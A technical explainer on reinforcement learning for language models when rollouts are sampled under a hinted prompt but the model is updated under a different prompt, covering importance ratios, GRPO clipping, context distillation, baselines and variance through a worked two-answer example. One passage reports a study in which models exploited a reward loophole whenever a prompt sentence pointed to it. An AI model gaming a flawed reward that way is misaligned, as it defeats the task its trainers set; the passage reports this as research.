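# Policy-gradient updates on rollouts sampled under a different prompt than the update prompt

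## Sampling prompt, update prompt and the importance ratio

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most methods use the same prompt to generate answers and to update the model, but some use two. The model generates an answer under the *sampling prompt*, written $g$, which may contain a hint, feedback or an extra instruction. The optimiser then computes the probability of the same text as an answer to a different prompt, the *update prompt*, written $x$.

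A hint can help the model solve problems on which it would otherwise never earn a reward. A developer may also want an instruction's effect to last after the instruction is removed from the prompt. When a flaw in the scoring rule rewards cheating, changing the prompt can influence which habits the model learns from the flawed score.

The swap breaks these methods' assumption that the text was sampled from the policy being updated, which here is the model conditioned on $x$. A trainer who wants to measure and improve performance under $x$ needs to correct for this. But if the aim is to make behaviour from $g$ appear under $x$, the trainer may not want a correction, since a full one cancels the shift that the hint or instruction produced.

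### The policy gradient and its assumption

In reinforcement learning a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, set out how a language model fits this description. The situation is the prompt together with the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one complete response, or one episode of actions in a task with several steps. Its probability is a product over its $T$ tokens:

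$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A reward $r(y)$ scores the response. On mathematics problems, it is usually 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$.

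Nobody can add up all possible responses, but the gradient of $J$ has a form that sampling can estimate. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability that the model writes $y$. When a trainer samples rollouts from the model, each response already appears with this probability, so the trainer can estimate the sum, called the *policy gradient*, by averaging $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the batch. The update pushes up each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its reward. In practice, trainers replace the reward with an *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline, so that responses better than the baseline become more probable and worse ones become less probable.

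The shortcut works only if the rollouts come from the policy being updated. If they come from another distribution $q$, sampling weights each $y$ by $q(y)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so the average estimates a different quantity. This happens even in ordinary training, because the first update on a batch changes the policy slightly and a second update then uses rollouts from the old policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that taking many steps on the same data in this way is not well justified and often produces destructively large updates.

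The standard repair is to weight each rollout by an *importance ratio*, its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y)}\,r(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y)].$$

Responses get less weight if $q$ produces them more often than $\pi_\theta$ does, and more weight if it produces them less often. The equation requires $q$ to give some probability to every rewarded response that $\pi_\theta$ could write, because weighting cannot make up for responses that are never sampled.

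### GRPO and the clip

The method behind most of the work on language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the model, to supply the baseline. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and uses the group itself:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

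Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which hints are meant to prevent.

GRPO takes the rest of its objective from PPO, the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy with the parameters it had when it wrote the batch. The ratio for one token is

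$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and the trainer maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr).$$

The clip function moves any value outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes out the effect of the minimum on the gradient case by case. A token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient if its ratio is at most 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage keeps its gradient if its ratio is at least 0.8. Otherwise, the gradient is zero. The rule is deliberately one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, with a ratio of 0.5 for example, it keeps its gradient because the update would raise its probability again.

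All of this presupposes that the ratio starts at 1 and drifts away from it slowly. Schulman and colleagues wanted to stop a batch from pushing the new policy far from the old one, and they tested the clip on that task. On seven simulated robotics problems, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, training without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, while training with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. Widening the interval to $\varepsilon=0.3$ lowered the score to 0.70. The distances involved were tiny: in the first update on one of these problems, the clipped objective peaked where the new policy had a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical.)

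The importance ratio multiplies the gradient, which corrects for out-of-date samples, and determines when the clip removes the gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these two roles separately in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, training a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with two updates per batch. Removing the multiplication barely affected stability, whereas removing the clip made training unstable. With only two updates per batch and the same prompt for sampling and updating, the ratio has little time to change, so there is little to correct. The result therefore does not justify leaving out corrections in general.

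Zhang and colleagues also trained with one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. The model still learns because the ratio's derivative is not zero, and the objective reduces to the plain policy gradient. But clipping never takes effect, and in their runs GRPO improved for a while and then collapsed. The original *DeepSeekMath* run also made one update after each round of sampling. A ratio of 1 is therefore normal in GRPO, and it is misleading only when the prompt has changed and the ratio does not reflect that change.

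### One response, two prompts, three ratios

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to prove that the absolute value of the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The model fails every time, but some proofs succeed once the trainer adds the hint "consider $\|a-b\|^2\ge 0$". The sampling prompt $g$ is the problem with the hint, and the update prompt $x$ is the problem alone, which is all that a user will type. The trainer must then choose which prompt to use in the numerator of the importance ratio and which to use in the denominator.

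| Ratio | Formula for one token | Value before any parameter has moved | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid g,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g,y_{<t})}$ | 1 | Answering well when the hint is there |
| Cross-prompt | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g,y_{<t})}$ | Depends on how much the hint changed the token's probability | Answering well without the hint |
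| Update-prompt | $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$ | 1 | Writing without the hint what the model wrote, and got rewarded for, with it |

The matched ratio is statistically sound because the samples come from $g$ and the update concerns $g$, so this is ordinary GRPO on a different prompt. But the goal is to improve the model on $x$, and a skill learned with the hint may not carry over to the bare problem. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, leaving the hint's tokens out of the loss does not help, because the model still reads the hint before every token that does count. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows a skill staying tied to its prompt when the prompt changed between training and testing. Two models trained with a sentence in the prompt that pointed to a loophole exploited it nearly every time, but almost never did so when that sentence was removed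 at test time.

The cross-prompt ratio is the standard correction. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that, for a whole response, weighting the reward by $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid g)$ recovers the expected reward under $x$ exactly, subject to the condition above that $g$ can produce every rewarded response. In their setting, $g$ contains a failed first attempt and a critique of it. With this weighting, the gradient is on average the same as if the responses had been sampled under $x$. The hint changes which responses the trainer sees, and therefore the noise in the estimate.

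With the update-prompt ratio, the trainer scores the text under $x$ in both halves and ignores where it came from. At the first step the ratio is 1 for every token, however strongly the hint shaped the response. The gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid g)}\bigl[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

which is not the gradient of expected reward under $x$. If the advantage is simply 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, this is supervised training on the model's own correct hinted answers with the hint deleted. Song and colleagues derive this version and the cross-prompt version from a single formula, in which the only difference is the policy in the denominator.

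The choice of baseline also affects the objective here. In on-policy training, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected gradient, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. It does not average to zero over samples from $g$, so raising all advantages by the same amount adds a push towards imitating the hinted text, whether that text is good or bad.

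Experiments have given conflicting results on whether omitting the correction does harm. Agrawal and colleagues report that the reward eventually collapsed when they trained on hinted rollouts without the correction, while Song and colleagues got their best results without it.

### Context distillation

Without the reward, the update-prompt method is an older idea called *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without some text in its prompt as it does when the text is there. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it as a replacement for a long prompt that is always present, since such a prompt takes up limited context window space and adds computation every time the model runs.

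Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave the procedure a general form. A model receives a task input with detailed instructions and writes a response. The trainer then fine-tunes the same model to produce the final answer from a shorter prompt. In one experiment, the shorter prompt had no instructions. Averaged over ten language tasks, the model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 before this training to 34.7 after it, compared with 43.4 for the model that could read the instructions. Fine-tuning thus gave the model most of the benefit of the instructions, while it read about eleven times fewer tokens per task.

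An importance correction would have defeated the purpose of that experiment, because weighting each response by its probability without the instructions would have cancelled the difference that the training was meant to pass on. For the same reason, context distillation has no protection against bad instructions or bad answers. The model learns to copy what it wrote, and only a reward or a filter can separate the useful part from the rest.

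A later version avoids the mismatch by sampling rollouts under the update prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student model writes its response without the context, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher that can see the context. Behaviour under the original prompt can still suffer, since such training does not constrain it. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving the student back the context it had learned from lowered its accuracy in most of the settings tested.

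### Parameter drift and the context ratio

The cross-prompt ratio mixes two things that have little to do with each other. Agrawal and colleagues separate them by multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probability under $x$:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{parameter drift}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g,y_{<t})}}_{\text{context ratio}}$$

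The drift factor is the update-prompt ratio, which starts at 1 and changes as the optimiser takes steps. The context ratio contains only old-policy probabilities, so training on the batch cannot change it. The mismatch it measures is fully present before the first optimiser step, and smaller steps or fresher samples do not reduce it.

The clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues agrees with the unclipped one near the old parameters, because every ratio equals 1 at those parameters. The cross-prompt ratio can be far from 1 even before the first update. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.09 to 0.9, the ratio starts at 0.1, well outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The clip then removes the token's gradient if the advantage is negative, and keeps it, scaled by 0.1, if the advantage is positive. At the first step, the clip therefore depends on how much the hint changed each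 token's probability, rather than on how far the policy has drifted.

The context ratios of tokens drawn under $g$ average exactly 1, provided that every token possible under $x$ is also possible under $g$. The tokens that the hint favours are drawn often and have ratios below 1, so the tokens it disfavours must have ratios above 1 to keep that average. The rarer the disfavoured tokens are, the larger their ratios have to be.

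### Ratios for a token and for a whole response

GRPO weights each token by that token's ratio alone. Cai and colleagues derive the exact correction, which weights the token at position $t$ by the product of the ratios at positions 1 to $t$. The ratio at position $t$ corrects for the choice of that token. The earlier ratios, which GRPO leaves out, correct for the probability of generating the text before it.

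When the only mismatch is drift, this omission matters little in short responses. Song and colleagues describe the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the full product, valid when the logarithm of each ratio is close to zero. A hint can violate that condition with a single token. In the vector proof, suppose the hint leads the model to open with the expansion of $\|a-b\|^2$, a line it would almost never write unaided. After that line, the remaining algebra follows with or without the hint, so the later tokens have ratios near 1. Token-level correction gives the opening little weight and the rest of the proof nearly full weight, although the model would almost never have reached the rest under $x$.

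The full product fixes this but adds a lot of noise. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, Cai and colleagues' formula gives the product a variance of about 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the two options as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance, with the token-level ratio biased but much less variable than the unbiased whole-response ratio.

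*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) applies the ratio and the clip to the whole response, on the grounds that the reward belongs to the whole response. It takes the $T$-th root of the product of all $T$ token ratios. This is their geometric mean, which keeps a few unusual tokens from dominating. That is a sensible way to monitor drift, which spreads over the whole text, but the effect of a hint may be concentrated in a few tokens. If three tokens in a response of 1,000 have a ratio of 0.1 and the others a ratio of 1, the exact weight for the response is 0.001, but the geometric mean is 0.993.

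## A two-response example worked by hand

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a problem, A and B. It gives A with probability 0.9 under the sampling prompt and 0.2 under the update prompt. We treat each answer as a single token. The model's parameters have not changed since it generated the batch, so the difference in probabilities comes entirely from the change of prompt.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
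| Probability under the sampling prompt $g$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the update prompt $x$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross-prompt ratio | 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 | 0.8/0.1 = 8 |
| Slope of the log-probability under $x$ in A's logit | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The last row concerns *logits*, the scores that training changes. A language model gives each possible token a logit and converts the logits into probabilities, so that $\pi(A\mid x)=e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$. Raising A's logit $z_A$ slightly raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers that of B at a rate of 0.2. Every gradient below is taken with respect to $z_A$, so a positive gradient makes A more probable under $x$. The example ignores that in a real network both prompts share the same parameters, so an update under $x$ also changes behaviour under $g$.

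The expected reward is 0.9 under $x$ and 0.55 under $g$, so the sampling prompt makes this model perform worse, as an instruction that brings out a bad habit would. Swapping the rewards of the two responses makes $g$ a helpful hint, with an expected reward of 0.95 under $g$ and 0.6 under $x$.

### Exact correction equals ordinary training

Ordinary training samples from the model under $x$. Its expected gradient adds up probability, reward and slope for each answer:

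$$0.2\times0.5\times0.8+0.8\times1\times(-0.2)=-0.08.$$

The update makes A less probable, as it should. With samples from $g$ and cross-prompt weights, the sum is

$$0.9\times0.222\times0.5\times0.8+0.1\times8\times1\times(-0.2)=-0.08.$$

The results agree because frequency times weight gives back the probability under $x$: 0.9 × 0.222 is 0.2, and 0.1 × 8 is 0.8. The general proof is the same cancellation. Agrawal and colleagues state it for whole responses. Write $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ for the probabilities of response $y$ under $x$ and under $g$, and $s(y)$ for the gradient of $\log p(y)$. Then

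$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y)\,s(y)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\,s(y)=\nabla_\theta J.$$

As before, $q(y)$ must be positive for every rewarded response that the model could write under $x$. If the model always answered A under $g$, the batch would contain only A, with a weight of 0.2/1, and the gradient would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.08. The correct gradient is −0.08, and more samples would not fix the error. Subtracting a baseline makes the condition stricter, because responses with zero reward can then also have nonzero advantages. $q(y)$ must then be positive for every response the model could write under $x$, a condition that *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) calls common support. The weights average 1 when this condition holds, so a trainer who checked them would notice that they average only 0.2 in the batch containing only A.

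Common sampling settings can violate this condition. Agrawal and colleagues sampled with a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a hint raised A's probability to 0.96, this setting would exclude B.

In expectation, a perfect correction thus removes whatever the change of prompt was meant to add. Any sampling prompt that meets the support condition gives −0.08, whether it asks the model to be honest or to lie. The prompt still affects what a finite batch contains. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts without a hint and half the time with one. A group of 16 unhinted attempts will almost always be useless, while a hinted group will contain successes. But the average weight of those successes is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.

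GRPO adds a smaller discrepancy because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 under $g$ and 0.2 under $x$, so the corrected gradient is −0.53, while ordinary GRPO would give −0.40. The direction is the same, but the problem gets a different weight relative to the others in the batch.

### Without a correction, the baseline decides whether the model imitates

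Now give both answers a weight of 1, as the update-prompt ratio does at the first step. With raw rewards, the gradient is

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.8+0.1\times1\times(-0.2)=+0.34.$$

The update makes A, the worse answer, more probable. A has half the reward of B, but it is sampled nine times as often, and each sample raises its probability. If training continued on this data, the probability of A under $x$ would settle at 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, and the expected reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.59. More generally, when all rewards are positive, an uncorrected update moves the policy towards the sampling distribution reweighted by reward (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*).

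Centring the rewards on 0.55, the mean under $g$, gives A an advantage of −0.05 and B an advantage of 0.45. The gradient becomes

$$0.9\times(-0.05)\times0.8+0.1\times0.45\times(-0.2)=-0.045.$$

The sign is now right, although neither the samples nor the weights have changed. For any baseline $b$, the uncorrected gradient is $0.34-0.7b$. The factor 0.7 is the average slope over samples from $g$, and it equals the gap between A's two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2. In general,

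$$\mathbb{E}_q[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=\operatorname{Cov}_q(r,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)+(\bar r_q-b)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta],$$

where $\bar r_q$ is the mean reward under $g$ and every gradient is taken under $x$. The covariance compares the sampled responses with one another. The other term is pure imitation: it pulls the policy under $x$ towards the sampling distribution if the baseline is below $\bar r_q$, and pushes it away if the baseline is above. In ordinary training this term is always zero. After a change of prompt, it vanishes only if the baseline equals the mean reward of the distribution that produced the samples.

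GRPO's group mean meets that requirement as long as the whole group comes from $g$. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that including the response being judged in the mean only scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses. A baseline that doesn't come from $g$ brings the imitation term back. For example, using the mean reward under $x$, 0.9, as the baseline gives a gradient of −0.29, more than three times the correct size.

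Some trainers lower the baseline on purpose. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that AsymRE, which subtracts slightly less than the group mean, amounts to the ordinary centred loss plus a term for imitating the older policy that generated the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) supports lowering the baseline by arguing that another policy's failures are not especially worth learning from, and that imitation keeps the model close to behaviour that the data cover. In the example, lowering the baseline from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the gradient from −0.045 to +0.025.

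Centring removes the pull towards $g$ but does not turn the result into the gradient for $x$. The centred, uncorrected gradient on a response's logit is $q(y)(r(y)-\bar r_q)$, which is exactly the gradient from ordinary training under $g$, but the trainer applies it under $x$. The sign is always right with only two responses, because the better one is above average under both prompts, but it can be wrong with three. Suppose an answer C has a reward of 0.7 and is so rare under both prompts that it leaves the averages unchanged. The uncorrected update raises C's logit because 0.7 is above the average of 0.55 under $g$, whereas ordinary training under $x$ lowers it because 0.7 is below the average of 0.9 under $x$.

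Centring also limits what a trainer can transfer from $g$ to $x$. Suppose every response under $g$ opens with the same words. Those words receive positive advantages in the good responses and negative advantages in the bad ones. If the responses are equally long, these cancel, and the uncorrected update neither reinforces nor discourages the opening. Traits shared by all the sampled responses would transfer to $x$ through the imitation term, which centring has removed, but traits associated with higher reward within the group still transfer.

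Centring also makes training less stable. The exact gradient shrinks as A becomes rare under $x$, and at a probability of 1% it is −0.005. The uncorrected centred gradient stays at −0.045 however rare A becomes, because the samples keep coming from $g$. Le Roux and colleagues show that an objective of this kind has no upper bound, because the model can always increase it by making a penalised response less likely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a fixed set of its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Without importance weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the output was degenerate. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but reached a lower accuracy than their method, which also used the incorrect ones.

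### Capping the weights

Truncation limits the large weights. With a cap of 2, A keeps its weight of 0.222, and B's falls from 8 to 2. The raw-reward gradient becomes

$$0.9\times0.222\times0.5\times0.8+0.1\times2\times1\times(-0.2)=+0.04,$$

and the centred one becomes −0.008 − 0.018 = −0.026. Truncation has restored part of the uncorrected behaviour, including the dependence on the baseline. With raw rewards, any cap below 4 gives the wrong sign. With centred rewards the sign is right, but the gradient is only a third of its correct size.

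A cap shrinks large weights and leaves small ones unchanged. The large weights belong to responses that are much more likely under the update prompt $x$ than under $g$, so the capped estimate gives those responses too little influence.

Han and Hu examine how such limits interact with the baseline. Under exact weighting, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Truncation, masking and clipping break this property. In the example, adding 1 to both rewards moves the capped gradient from +0.04 to +0.16. To fix this, they estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient of the log-probability. When each response has a single weight, subtracting the group mean already does this, and the covariance in the example is −0.026.

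When each token has its own weight, subtracting the group mean does not remove the bias from capping. Capping leaves a nonzero average update at each position, and this average differs between responses because it depends on the text written so far. Han and Hu recommend calculating the average over the whole vocabulary at every position and subtracting it, a step called *score centring*. GRPO subtracts the group mean and uses token ratios, so capping those ratios introduces this bias.

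TOPR, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, gives every response with a positive reward a weight of 1, whatever its ratio, and gives each failure its true ratio, capped at 1. The model therefore imitates successes at full strength and stops suppressing failures once they have become unlikely. Capping all weights at 1 reached a slightly higher peak accuracy in their experiments, but TOPR held up better when correct answers were scarce. They also varied the baseline to change the relative influence of correct and wrong answers. Accuracy was highest when correct answers made up 10–20% of the effective total, whether their actual share of the data was 10% or 50%.

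TOPR corrects for the change of prompt only on failed responses. A hinted success gets full weight even if the model would almost never have produced it without the hint. This is useful if the goal is to carry hinted behaviour over to the unhinted prompt, but the update no longer estimates the gradient under $x$.

### Clipping favours the sampling prompt

We now apply the usual clip, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, to the cross-prompt ratios and centred rewards. A has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.222, below the lower limit, and B has a positive advantage and a ratio of 8, above the upper limit, so the clip removes both gradients. The update is therefore zero at the first step, and further steps on the same batch also change nothing unless updates on other problems move these probabilities.

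If the rewards are swapped, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, the mean under $g$ is 0.95 and the advantages are +0.05 for A and −0.45 for B. A now has a positive advantage and a low ratio, and B has a negative advantage and a high ratio, so both keep their gradients. B has its full weight of 8, and the result is +0.08, the same as ordinary training under $x$ would give.

| Update | Gradient when B is better | Gradient when A is better |
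|---|---|---|
| Exact correction, or ordinary training under $x$ | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| No correction, raw rewards | +0.34 | +0.71 |
| No correction, centred rewards | −0.045 | +0.045 |
| Weights capped at 2, raw rewards | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Weights capped at 2, centred rewards | −0.026 | +0.026 |
| Clip at 0.8 and 1.2, centred rewards | 0 | +0.08 |

The clip removes a token's gradient in only two cases. In the first, the ratio is above 1.2 and the advantage is positive, so the token is already more probable under $x$ than it was under $g$, and the update would raise its probability further. In the second, the ratio is below 0.8 and the advantage is negative, so the token is already less probable under $x$, and the update would lower its probability further. The clip therefore blocks only updates that would move the policy under $x$ further from the sampling distribution, and allows those that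 would bring it closer.

*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the PPO clip as a one-sided trust region, which limits how far the policy may move from a reference point. That reference point is the policy's own recent behaviour in ordinary training, but the model's behaviour under another prompt when the cross-prompt ratio is used. Suppose A is the better answer and the trainer reuses the batch for many steps. In ordinary training, A would lose its gradient once its probability rose above 24%, and B would lose its gradient once its probability fell below 64%. With the cross-prompt ratio, A never loses its gradient, because even a probability of 100% gives a ratio of only 1.11. B loses its gradient only when its probability falls below 8%. By then the model gives A more than 92% of the time under $x$, slightly more often than it did under $g$.

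The same rule also stops gradients from canceling on an opening that all responses share. Suppose every response begins with a phrase that $g$ made ten times as likely, so that its ratio is 0.1. Only the good responses keep their gradient on that phrase. These gradients are small, because each has a weight of 0.1, but they all raise the phrase's probability under $x$, even though the phrase had nothing to do with the reward.

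*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects to these small weights. In its example, a token in a successful response has fallen from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1, so it gets a weight of only 1/9, even though its probability has the furthest to rise. The objection is right that small weights slow learning, but they also keep the expectation correct, because such tokens appear far more often in the samples than they would under the policy being trained. Raising the weights speeds up imitation but biases the estimate.

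The clip does not limit high ratios on tokens with negative advantages. If $g$ gave B a probability of 0.001, B's weight would be 800 and would not be clipped. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that this missing limit affects GRPO more than PPO. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so a useful token rarely gets a large negative one, whereas GRPO assigns a failed response's penalty to every token in it, including useful ones. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) adds a second limit, known as *dual clipping*, which holds a penalised token's contribution to the objective constant once its ratio exceeds a threshold $c$, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With $c=3$, the exchanged-rewards case loses B's gradient contribution of +0.072 and keeps only A's +0.008.

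### How much the weights cost in noise

The exact correction is right on average, but single batches can be far off. The usual measure is the weights' second moment, the average of their squares:

$$0.9\times0.222^2+0.1\times8^2=6.44.$$

Since the weights average 1, dividing the number of rollouts by their second moment, 6.44, gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. This is about 16% of the number of rollouts, or roughly ten for 64 rollouts. Nearly all of the second moment comes from B, which has a weight of 8 and appears in one of ten samples on average. A group of eight has a 43% chance of not containing B, in which case all its rewards are equal and it gives GRPO no learning signal.

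The effective sample size doesn't account for the rewards, so it is only a guide to precision. With raw rewards, the gradient from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.51 under exact correction and 0.24 in ordinary training, so exact correction needs about 4.5 times as many rollouts for the same precision. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 from the rewards reduces the standard deviation of the exactly corrected gradient to 0.21 without changing its mean.

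These figures help explain why an uncorrected update can work well in practice. With centred rewards, its standard deviation is only 0.015, although its average of −0.045 is off by 0.035. In a batch of fewer than about 37 rollouts, the uncorrected estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the corrected one. However, the bias has the same direction in every batch, so averaging over many batches reduces the noise but not the bias.

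Length makes the problem much worse. If the token ratios are independent, the second moment of their product is the product of their second moments. A value of 1.02 per token means that each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 14%. Over 100 tokens the second moment reaches 7, slightly worse than in the two-response example. Over 1,000 tokens it reaches

$$1.02^{1000}\approx4\times10^8,$$

which leaves an effective sample size of one in 400 million.

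Le Roux and colleagues saw milder signs of this when they trained with untruncated whole-response weights. Under their default settings, accuracy matched that of TOPR, but the gradients grew as the model moved away from its training data. A separate limit on the size of each gradient had masked the problem. When they loosened that limit and trained on data with 60% wrong answers, the share of invalid solutions rose from 12% before training to 31% at the end.

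Agrawal and colleagues give a more encouraging bound. If adding one token to the hint changes the log-probability of the next response token by at most $\eta$, then the context ratio for a hint of $n$ tokens has a second moment of at most $e^{2n\eta}$. The bound depends on the length of the hint, not the response, which favours short hints. But it applies to the ratio of one response token, while their proof that the correction is unbiased uses the whole-response weight, the product of those ratios over all tokens. The two guarantees therefore apply to different estimators, and their training runs used the token-level one.

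### What token-level ratios leave out

Token-level weighting avoids the product by giving each token its own ratio, which has a second moment of 1.02 in the case above, whatever the length of the response. But it changes the objective. The text before each token still follows the sampling policy's distribution, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that the same is true of the continuations, which determine the reward that each token receives.

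Suppose each answer in the example has a second token whose probability, given the first token, is the same under both prompts. Its ratio is then 1 after both A and B. Exact weighting multiplies this by the first token's ratio, so the second token gets a weight of 0.222 after A and 8 after B. Token-level weighting gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. As a result, 90% of the weight at the second position goes to text that follows A, although the model would open with A only 20% of the time under $x$.

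If the model had separate parameters for every opening, this would matter little at the final token, because the update after each opening would still have the right direction and only its relative size would be wrong. But a network shares its parameters across all texts, so an update after one opening also changes its predictions after others.

Token-level weighting can also give earlier tokens too much credit. Suppose an opening is equally likely under both prompts but leads to a correct answer only when the hint supplies a later step. The opening's ratio is 1, so it gets full credit for a success that the model could not reach under $x$. Cai and colleagues' exact weight, the product of the ratios up to the current token, avoids this problem only because their formula uses advantages calculated under the policy being updated. GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards of responses sampled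 under $g$, so an exact correction must also include the ratios of later tokens.

The error in the first-order approximation mentioned earlier grows quickly as the ratios move away from 1. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) writes each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and replaces the product with $1+\sum_t\delta_t$. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the exact product is 1.0201 and the approximation gives 1.02. For two tokens with B's ratio of 8, the exact product is 64 and the approximation gives 15.

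*FlashREINFORCE* bounds the gap between the token-level objective and the true one by $2A_{\max}(\sum_t\varepsilon_t)^2$. $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies can give to any set of next tokens at position $t$. A hint that almost determines a single token makes one $\varepsilon_t$ close to 1. The bound is then about twice the largest advantage, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

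Han and Hu identify another weakness. Improving the token-level objective guarantees improvement only over the policy that produced the samples, and only if the new policy stays close to it. In the example, that policy has an expected reward of 0.55, so a model could improve on it and still fall far short of the 0.9 it already achieves under $x$.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced a training collapse to the missing weight on earlier text. They used the same prompt throughout, and their mismatch came from old data because they made 1,024 updates between rounds of sampling. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the usual clip removed more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. Widening the clip interval to [0, 5] brought quick gains, then a collapse.

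They then looked for the tokens responsible. In responses with negative advantages, they marked every token whose ratio had fallen below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001. Removing only the marked tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the unmarked tokens after the first marked one did, even though their ratios were unremarkable. The marked tokens already had tiny weights and could do little harm, while the later tokens kept substantial weights even though the current model would almost never have generated the text before them.

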